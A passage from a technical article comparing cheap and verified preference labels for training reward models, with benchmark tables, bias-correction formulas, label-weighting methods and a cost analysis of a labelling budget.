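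The labels still worked well. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter base model on several datasets, and at this scale the choice of pairs mattered more than their number. The 4,918 science pairs alone gave 78.4% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, while Skywork's older dataset of about 80,000 pairs gave 73.6% and 64.9%. All of HelpSteer3 together scored about the same as the science pairs (78.5% and 68.9%). Combining everything except the multilingual pairs raised the JudgeBench score to 73.7%.

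The coding pairs show how instructions to raters affect the result. A model trained only on these pairs did poorly on the benchmarks' coding questions, scoring 54.8% on those in JudgeBench. Raters had considered comments and coding style as well as correctness, but the benchmarks measure only correctness.

### The best dataset depends on the test

The Skywork team used the same method to train one reward model on each of about 40 public datasets and mixtures. The table shows a selection, with accuracy in per cent. The last column is the average across all seven benchmarks, including the two versions of RewardBench.

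| Training data | PPE, Arena votes | PPE, correct answers | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes, 100,000 | 69.4 | 60.3 | 57.3 | 58.4 | 59.8 | 61.7 |
| Arena votes, 55,000 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 55.6 | 62.8 | 62.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 61.5 | 55.9 | 59.8 | 66.3 | 61.1 | 63.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 66.6 | 70.4 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.4 | 61.8 | 68.2 | 71.8 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
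| Mixture used for the language model OLMo 2 1B | 63.1 | 61.4 | 72.4 | 71.4 | 66.5 | 69.4 |
| All datasets combined | 65.5 | 63.3 | 73.7 | 70.2 | 64.0 | 68.9 |

Training on the larger set of Arena votes gave the best predictions of new Arena votes but some of the weakest results overall. A company that wants to win votes on that platform should buy votes from its users, because theirs are the tastes it has to match. HelpSteer3 is a better choice for a company that wants to detect small errors, since training on it gave an RM-Bench score 12 points higher with less than half as many pairs.

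However, the careful human labels in the table did not always give better results. The smaller set of Arena votes beat HelpSteer3 by more than 4 points on PPE's questions with correct answers, even though no one had asked the voters to check anything. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, averaged slightly higher than HelpSteer3. Quantity also mattered among careful labels. HelpSteer3 has over four times as many pairs as HelpSteer2 and scored 4.6 points higher on average, though it also covers more kinds of task.

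Combining all datasets gave a lower average score than the best single mixture, which agrees with the result for the 12 million uncurated pairs. Combining labels from people or models with different standards can cancel out some of what a reward model learns from each set, even if each set is reasonably accurate by its own standard.

Benchmarks are imperfect measures of reward models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained policies with two of their reward models and compared them on Arena Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to 500 difficult prompts. The reward model trained on multilingual pairs scored higher on RM-Bench than the English one (82.4% against 79.9%), but its policy scored lower on Arena Hard (69.8 against 87.0). The starting model scored 62.4. The English reward model is more easily swayed by long responses, and an AI judge may have the same weakness, so the higher Arena Hard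 score does not prove that the policy is better.

### Reward models from 2026

New releases give some support to both sides. The strongest case for unverified labels is *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which trained reward models on what users wrote after receiving an answer. An AI model classified follow-up messages in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, as rejection, correction, engagement or satisfaction. Discarding unclear cases left 186,000 responses, labelled individually rather than in preference pairs.

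The researchers' 8-billion-parameter model beat several older reward models with up to 70 billion parameters on some benchmarks. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more attractive style, it scored 69.7%, while the best older model in the comparison scored 62.8%. The researchers suggest that users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. Such complaints may follow a real check. For example, a user who writes that the code doesn't run has tested it, unlike a rater who only reads it.

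Peng and colleagues' model and one model in the second Skywork series both start from Qwen3-8B, although Peng and colleagues did not compare theirs with that series. The Skywork model scored almost the same on the hardest part of RM-Bench (70.1%) and much higher on PPE's questions with correct answers (75.1% against 65.6%) and on Arena votes (70.6% against 62.5%). It also learned from 26 million pairs, so the difference doesn't show which kind of label is more useful.

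In the same project, a small systematic error had a large effect. Users often complained when the chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. An AI check found 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data, and corrected their labels. On RM-Bench pairs where refusing was right, the 4-billion-parameter model preferred the refusal 28.5% of the time without the correction and 90.4% with it. But accuracy on harmless prompts that the model should answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. A random sample of a few hundred labels would have contained only one or two of these errors, so a developer has to know to check for them specifically.

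Models also did consistently better when the same amount of training feedback came from ten times as many users. A small team of raters can't provide that variety, however carefully they check their labels.

Many researchers still train on small, selected datasets. *RRC* (August 2026) used HelpSteer3. *RightDiff* (November 2026) drew on about 109,000 pairs from four sources, including HelpSteer3 and Skywork's older dataset, and trained on roughly half of them. The continued use of such datasets is weak evidence that they are better, since they are also free, easy to handle and convenient for comparison with earlier work.

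One of the sources for *RightDiff* needs no raters, whether quick or careful. Its creators inserted bugs into programs and paired each broken version with a correct one, so they already knew which response was worse. They also removed telltale comments so that a reward model couldn't recognise the broken version by its style. But the method covers only errors that someone thought of inserting, and it can't label matters of taste.

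*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. The researchers altered captions from the web and treated each original as the better description. With equal numbers of pairs, a reward model trained on these comparisons improved more than one trained on a curated set with AI labels, though training changed only a small layer on top of a fixed model. The paper also cites Fan and colleagues, who trained a reward model for text without labels by treating a web page's real continuation as better than one taken from another page.

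Developers can also use existing votes more selectively. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights 155,577 Arena votes differently depending on the target, such as science and maths questions or difficult specialist prompts, which make up about 5.5% of Arena's data. This could make old votes more useful for a new purpose without new labels, but it can't correct an error that most voters made on the target prompts.

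## Experiments that split one budget between good and cheap labels

When one budget buys both verified and unverified labels, the best mix also depends on how training combines them. Several experiments suggest that treating both kinds alike wastes much of the money spent on verified labels.

### The best mix at four budgets

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* tested different mixes of correct and cheap labels at each budget, with correct labels priced at $1 and cheap ones at $0.10. The tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a suggested ending fits a short text. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters supplied the cheap labels. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters first on the cheap labels and then on correct labels for other questions.

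The table shows the best mix for each budget, averaged over three question sets. The label counts and budget shares are approximate because they are calculated from rounded label shares.

| Budget | Cheap labels as a share of all labels | What the budget buys | Share of the money spent on cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 650 cheap | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 1,220 cheap, 135 correct | About half | 77% |
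| $1,025 | 30% | 420 cheap, 980 correct | 4% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 4,097 correct | 0% | 87% |

With $65, a developer can't afford enough correct labels for the model to learn much, and 650 unreliable labels work better than 65 correct ones. At $257, the model has already learned most of what it can from cheap labels, so spending part of the money on correct labels helps more than buying only cheap ones. With $4,097, the developer can buy enough correct labels to do without cheap ones. The bias-variance calculation predicts this same shift from quantity to quality.

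The exact split doesn't always matter. At $1,025, two variants of the training method also peaked at 82%, but with 90% cheap labels instead of 30%. Spending half the money on cheap labels therefore worked about as well as spending 4% on them. Changing the method could matter more. Putting two example questions with cheap labels in front of each training question raised accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%, nearly as high as plain training reached with four times the money.

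The dollar amounts in the table are units, not real prices. If a verified label costs $10, the $1,025 row corresponds to a budget of $10,250. The price of the cheap labels is also an assumption. The small model that produced them learned its task from 8,000 correct labels, which would cost more than any budget in the table, and the researchers did not count that cost. The model stands in for any unreliable source of labels.

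### What changes with larger models and with preferences

Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 256 or 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, but they brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten. The researchers call the GPT-4o-mini result weak evidence because OpenAI's earlier training may have made these questions especially easy for that model.

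These experiments are from 2024 and use questions with correct answers, not preferences. They also depend on the model having already learned most of the answers from other text, so that a few hundred labels can teach it to report which answer is right. A reward model could likewise learn to prefer accurate responses, but it would still misjudge the vaccine pair if it didn't know the storage limit. More verified labels on other topics would not teach it that limit.

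A reward model probably also needs more labels than these tasks did before extra ones stop helping, as the gain from HelpSteer2 to the larger HelpSteer3 suggests. Cheap preference labels may therefore remain useful at budgets much higher than about a thousand times the price of a good label. Later experiments on preferences have mostly tested ways to combine the two kinds of label, with less focus on prices.

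### Relabelling the suspicious tenth

A budget can also be split by labeling many items once and using the rest to recheck some of them. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared three ways to use 12,000 labels on four language tasks. In the authors' own method, raters label 10,000 items once, and a model trained on those labels picks the 1,000 items whose labels least match its predictions. Two more raters then label each of these items, and the majority label is kept.

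| Use of the labels | Offensive language | Logical inference | Sentiment | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label for each of 12,000 items | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| Three labels for each of 4,000 items | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| One label for 10,000 items, two more for the most suspicious 1,000 | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |
| Best available label for each of 12,000 items (over budget) | 82.0 | 59.6 | 62.0 | 30.1 |

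The scores are averages over two or three models. Labelling every item three times gave the worst result on every task, which agrees with the theoretical case for labelling new items instead. Targeted relabelling scored 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than single labels. These gains are small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering.

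The choice of items seems to matter, though. When Chen and colleagues relabelled 1,000 random items instead, one of the models scored lower on all four tasks than it had with 12,000 single labels. On the sentiment task, 57% of the labels that their method selected were wrong, so a little under half of the relabelling money went to labels that were already correct. They also tried other splits on that task, and the best one spent a third of the budget on relabelling.

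The extra labels came from the same kinds of raters as the originals, so they could not correct biases those raters shared. Even the best available labels were mostly majority votes, and they improved the scores by only 0.5 to 1.5 points. The experiment therefore shows that removing random error helped little at this scale, but it leaves open what real verification would add.

### Measuring the error of cheap labels and subtracting it

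A developer can use a small verified set both as training examples and to measure how far off the cheap labels are, then correct all of the cheap labels at once.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often the more polished of two responses is really the better one. Quick raters label 10,000 pairs and choose the polished response in 60% of them. The developer picks 500 of these pairs at random and pays for verification. The estimate then takes three steps:

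1. **Average the cheap labels over all pairs.** This gives 60%.
2. **Measure their error on the verified pairs.** In the 500 pairs, quick raters chose the polished response 305 times (61%), but after checking it was better only 250 times (50%). The cheap labels are therefore 11 percentage points too high.
3. **Subtract the error.** The corrected estimate is 60% − 11 points = 49%.

As a formula,

corrected estimate = cheap average on all pairs − (cheap average on verified pairs − verified average on the same pairs)

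The correction removes the bias on average, however large it is, but it adds random error because 500 pairs measure the bias imprecisely. The size of this error depends on how often the two kinds of label disagree. Suppose checking changed 105 of the 500 labels, 80 away from the polished response and 25 towards it. The cheap labels are then wrong on 21% of pairs, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.0 points. The 500 verified labels alone would give 2.2 points, so the 10,000 cheap labels add very little. Weighting the cheap labels by about 0.6 in the formula instead of 1 would help more, making the combination as precise as 750 verified labels.

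The table compares three purchases at $10 per verified label and $1 per cheap one. The last column assumes cheap labels are wrong on only 5% of pairs, 4% in one direction and 1% in the other.

| Purchase | Cost | Standard error if 21% of cheap labels are wrong | Standard error if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 verified labels | $5,000 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 10,000 cheap labels, 500 of them verified, with the correction | $15,000 | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
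| 1,500 verified labels | $15,000 | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |

Cheap labels complement verified ones best when they are already fairly accurate. At a 21% error rate, existing cheap labels are worth using, but new ones are hardly worth buying at these prices. Even with the best weight and the best split, a $15,000 mix would improve only slightly on 1,500 verified labels alone. At a 5% error rate, the mix is the better purchase.

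### The same correction inside training

The subtraction also works for a training loss. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, applied it to models that generate images from text. Their loss is

average loss with cheap labels on all pairs + average of (loss with human label − loss with cheap label) on the human-labelled pairs

They show that this is the same as changing the label that the model has to predict. Let 1 mean that the first image is better and 0 that the second is. If a quarter of the pairs have human labels, a pair with a human label gets the target

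cheap label + 4 × (human label − cheap label)

When the two labels agree, the target is that label. When the cheap label is 1 and the human label is 0, the target is 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3, which pushes the model much harder than an ordinary label would. This compensates for similar pairs that have the same wrong cheap label but no human label. If each pair has a one-in-four chance of getting a human label, the average target is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0, which is correct.

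The team used 5,000 pairs of images, all labelled by people. For the main test, the team kept 1,250 of the human labels and had an AI model, Qwen2.5-VL, label the remaining pairs. This model agreed with people on 83% of pairs. The table gives average scores from PickScore, a reward model for images. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.02.

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
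|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, treated alike | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, with the correction | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The AI labels were almost useless by this measure without the correction, but with it, a quarter of the human labels gave about the same score as all of them. On a second dataset, where the AI model agreed with people on 93% of pairs, the correction made little difference because there was less bias to remove.

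PickScore is a somewhat circular measure here because the team also used it to choose the 5,000 pairs. The corrected model still beat the one that treated all labels alike when the team drew the pairs at random. Human raters who didn't know which model made each image favored the same models as PickScore, but the differences were modest. Excluding ties, they preferred the corrected model to the one that treated all labels alike in 54% of comparisons. They also preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected one in 54% of comparisons. The confidence intervals for both figures barely exclude 50%.

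The correction also made better use of additional AI labels. With the number of human labels fixed at 1,250, the score without the correction peaked at 8,800 AI-labelled pairs and then fell. With the correction, the score rose slightly until there were 38,800 pairs, and it fell less at 98,800. The added pairs were of lower quality, and even training on human labels alone gave worse results as more of these pairs were included.

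The labels in these experiments express taste in images, so nobody verified them. Qwen2.5-VL tended to reward images that matched the requested style, while people cared more about photographic realism and sometimes overlooked missing details. The correction moved the model towards the human raters, whether or not the raters had followed the prompt better than the model. Applied to text, the correction would move a reward model towards whatever the trusted raters prefer, so those raters have to check facts if the developer wants accuracy.

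### Why some verified pairs must be random

The correction assumes that the cheap labels are wrong as often on the verified pairs as on the others. Choosing the verified pairs at random ensures this, apart from chance variation. If a developer verifies only difficult pairs, the measured error will usually be too large for the easy ones, and the correction will overshoot. If raters are allowed to discard pairs they can't settle, the measured error may be too small.

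Pham and colleagues state their guarantee for any labelling probabilities, uniform or not, as long as every pair has a real chance of selection. Each verified pair is weighted by the inverse of its selection probability. If the developer knows these probabilities exactly, even large biases in the cheap labels don't bias the result. If they have to be estimated, the remaining bias depends on the product of the error in the probabilities and the error in the cheap labels, so accuracy in either one helps.

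The verified pairs must also be new to whoever supplies the cheap labels. When Pham and colleagues let the image model label pairs itself after training on the human labels, the correction raised its score only from 21.79 to 21.84. A model that has learned from the verified pairs makes few mistakes on them, so the measured error is too small. The same would happen if a developer put verified pairs into an AI judge's prompt as examples and then measured the judge's error on those pairs.

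### Weighting votes by their effect on a trusted set

A developer can give some cheap labels more influence than others instead of correcting them. The method in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026) learns a weight for each label. It trains a reward model on the weighted labels, calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the model's loss on a trusted set, adjusts the weights and repeats.

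In one test, the trusted set was 6,796 pairs on mathematics, science and coding, labeled by qualified raters or automatic checks. A reward model trained on about 155,000 ordinary Arena votes had a loss of 0.663 on separate pairs from the trusted source. Giving every pair a probability of 50% would result in a loss of 0.693, so the model had learned little about this domain from the votes. Training on the same votes with learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557.

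The researchers also mixed 45,000 human votes with 110,000 labels from the AI model Gemini 3 Flash. When they weighted all the labels equally, the mixture did no better than the human votes alone, but when they weighted them differently, it did better than either kind of label by itself. In another test, they added votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. The flagged votes made reward models worse, particularly when there were few human votes, but weighting reversed this in almost all cases.

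A developer can train on the trusted pairs, use them only to set the weights, or split them between the two. At every budget the researchers tried, the best reward model came from setting aside 250 pairs for the weights and training on the rest. All the methods also used another 100 pairs to decide when to stop training. A few hundred verified labels can therefore improve the use of tens of thousands of votes, at least in a domain where some of the votes are informative.

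Learning the weights takes several full training runs, but the researchers did these on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and reused the weights for models with up to 7 billion. The larger models also improved. The researchers then trained a simple rule that predicts a weight from the text of a pair, so new votes don't require repeating the whole procedure.

Since a weight can't fall below zero, the method can discard a wrong label but can't reverse it. In the paper's theoretical example, cheap labels are correct for half of the possible inputs and wrong for the rest, and weighting succeeds by selecting the correct half. If quick raters choose the polished response on nearly every vaccine question, there is no correct half to select. Subtracting a measured error can still help in that case, because it can push the reward model in the opposite direction from the votes.

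### A rule for dividing the money

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, treat the split itself as a quantity to optimise. Two AI models each guess an answer to every item at no cost. For a price of 1, a person says which guess is closer to the truth. For a higher price ρ, a person finds the true answer, which also settles the comparison. The constraint is

ρ × (number of true answers) + (number of comparisons) ≤ budget

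The method starts with a small set of items whose true answers are known. It uses them to estimate how much each kind of label would reduce the variance of the final estimate, depending on the two guesses. A different kind of label may be more useful when the guesses differ widely than when they nearly agree. The method then assigns every item a probability of getting a true answer, a comparison or nothing, draws at random according to those probabilities, and corrects the final estimate for the probabilities used.

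According to the theory, with no true answers or only a negligible share of them, the estimate does not converge on the right value however many comparisons the budget buys. Comparisons are worth adding only if they provide enough information to justify their price. Dong and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, the method does no worse than a natural baseline even if its preliminary estimates are poor. They tested it by estimating how hedged wording relates to the politeness of online requests, and report that it clearly outperformed the baselines.

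Unlike in preference labelling, the comparison in this setting follows exactly from the truth, so a rater who makes it is never wrong. In the vaccine example, a quick reader would always recognise that 12 hours is closer to the correct limit than 72. The method also estimates only one or a few quantities, not the many weights of a reward model. It is therefore a better guide to buying labels for an audit, such as an estimate of how often raters prefer a false claim, than to buying a training set.

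### Which pairs to verify

Random verification is inefficient at finding errors when most cheap labels are correct. The usual alternative is uncertainty sampling, which verifies the pairs on which a model is uncertain. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* tests this method. After training a model on cheap labels, the researchers bought correct labels for the questions to which it gave probabilities closest to 50%. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain no larger than the error bars. At $1,025 and $4,097, it made no difference. Uncertainty sampling also delays the project, since raters can't start on the correct labels until the first stage of training has finished.

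Uncertainty sampling misses errors that the model makes confidently. Suppose quick raters have labelled 10,000 pairs, and a reward model is trained on the labels. The model is unsure about 1,000 of the pairs, of which 40% are mislabelled, and confident about the other 9,000, of which 5% are mislabelled. The table shows how many wrong labels three ways of choosing 500 pairs to verify would find on average.

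| Pairs verified | Errors found | What the developer learns about the confident pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 uncertain | 200 | Nothing |
| 500 at random | About 42 | An error rate of 5%, give or take 1 point |
| 400 uncertain and 100 confident | 165 | An error rate of 5%, give or take 2 points |

The confident pairs contain 450 wrong labels, more than the 400 among the uncertain ones. They are also more likely to contain a shared bias, because a reward model that has learned the raters' preference for polish is confident about exactly the pairs that it and the raters both get wrong. The vaccine pair would be one of them. Verifying mostly uncertain pairs and a random sample of the confident ones finds most of the errors that targeting would find and still reveals such a bias. In the correction, each of the 400 verified uncertain pairs counts 2.5 times and each of the 100 verified confident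 pairs counts 90 times.

### Sending only the doubtful labels to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report the largest savings from targeting. Their method has an AI model label every pair, and then works in rounds on a random quarter of the dataset:

1. Train a reward model on the current labels and rank the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each label.
2. Reverse the labels with which it disagrees most strongly, without asking anyone.
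3. Have people label the next pairs in the ranking, up to 4% of the quarter per round.
4. Start the next round with the human labels, each repeated four times, and the AI labels with which the reward model agrees most.

The final reward model labels the whole dataset. On HH-RLHF, the method raised label accuracy from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6%, using human labels for 6% of the pairs, or about 9,700. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with the same number of randomly chosen human labels. On a dataset of summaries, the method raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0% using human labels for 7% of the pairs.

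Much of that advantage came from how the method used the human labels. In a test with a weaker AI labeller, five rounds without the repetition or the dropping of doubtful AI labels raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8%. With both steps, accuracy reached 87.7%. The random comparison just mixed human labels into the AI ones, so it doesn't show how well random labels would have worked with the same treatment.

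The 6% figure also depends on an unusual definition of a correct label. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed the labels it disagreed with (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries), and used the resulting set as the human labels in every experiment. These labels therefore agreed perfectly with a reward model, which made them unusually easy for another reward model to learn. Wu's smaller model reached only about 67% accuracy on the original HH-RLHF labels.

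Some of the reversals must have corrected mistakes. An AI judge preferred policies trained on the reversed labels to their starting model in 55.7% of comparisons, against 51.0% for policies trained on the original labels. But the procedure also reverses labels from people who noticed something that most raters missed. A verified label for the abrupt 12-hour answer would contradict what a reward model had learned from the quick readers, so it would probably be reversed.

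With 6% human labels, the method produced a policy that won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting model, more than the 55.7% with the full set of human labels. Xu and colleagues credit the removal of noisy labels. The result suggests that a reward model can be used to clean up random errors in its own training data, as other filtering experiments also found. It is much weaker evidence about systematic errors, because people see only the labels in which the reward model has low confidence. The exception is a check before the first round, when a user looks at fewer than one in a thousand pairs from the most confident part of the ranking. That is enough to notice that the AI model has misunderstood the task, but hardly enough to measure a bias that affects a few per cent of pairs.

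### Testing a $50,000 plan

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a $50,000 plan that splits the money equally between 50,000 verified labels and 500,000 guided AI labels. Attempts to price such a mix are rare.

The weakest assumption is that a verified label costs $0.50, which pays for two minutes of work at $15 an hour. That may be enough for a short response when software has already gathered the evidence. A rater who needs 10 minutes, as in *WebGPT*, costs $2.50 per label, so $25,000 buys 10,000 verified labels instead of 50,000. Time is also a limit, since 50,000 labels would take 17 to 25 weeks at the Skywork raters' pace.

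An equal split is also hard to justify by the labels' value as training data. If errors are random, a guided AI label on a close objective pair is worth 0.74 verified labels but costs a tenth as much as one, so a dollar spent on AI labels buys about seven times as much information. By this measure, nearly all the money should go to AI labels.

The argument for the verified labels is that they make the AI labels better. Without verified examples to guide the AI judges, each AI label would be worth only 0.25 verified ones. Across 500,000 pairs, guidance would raise the AI labels' total value from the equivalent of 125,000 verified labels to 370,000. That gain of 245,000 is about five times what the 50,000 verified labels contribute as training data. But guidance may not require all 50,000. The AI judges use at most eight examples at a time, and the paper doesn't report how their accuracy changes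 with the number of examples available. If 10,000 gave almost the same guidance, the plan would overspend on verification by $20,000.

People contributed more in a test of one round of the pipeline than they did in these figures. Filtering new pairs with unguided AI judges improved the reward model by only 0.1 points. Filtering by people brought it 2.3 points above the model trained on the seed data, and guided AI labels added another 0.9. Labels that agree with people 75% of the time should have added more than 0.1 points if their errors were random, so the unguided judges probably made systematic errors. The paper doesn't give the cost of each step, so the gains per dollar can't be compared.

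The plan also needs verified labels to measure error rates. To estimate an error rate of 7% to within 1 percentage point, a developer needs about 2,500 random pairs that the AI judges have not seen as examples. Labeling them costs $1,250 at $0.50 per label and $6,250 at $2.50. Separate estimates for ten subjects would take 25,000 pairs, or half of the verified labels in the plan. Skywork's own verified pairs would not work well for this because the team did not choose them at random.
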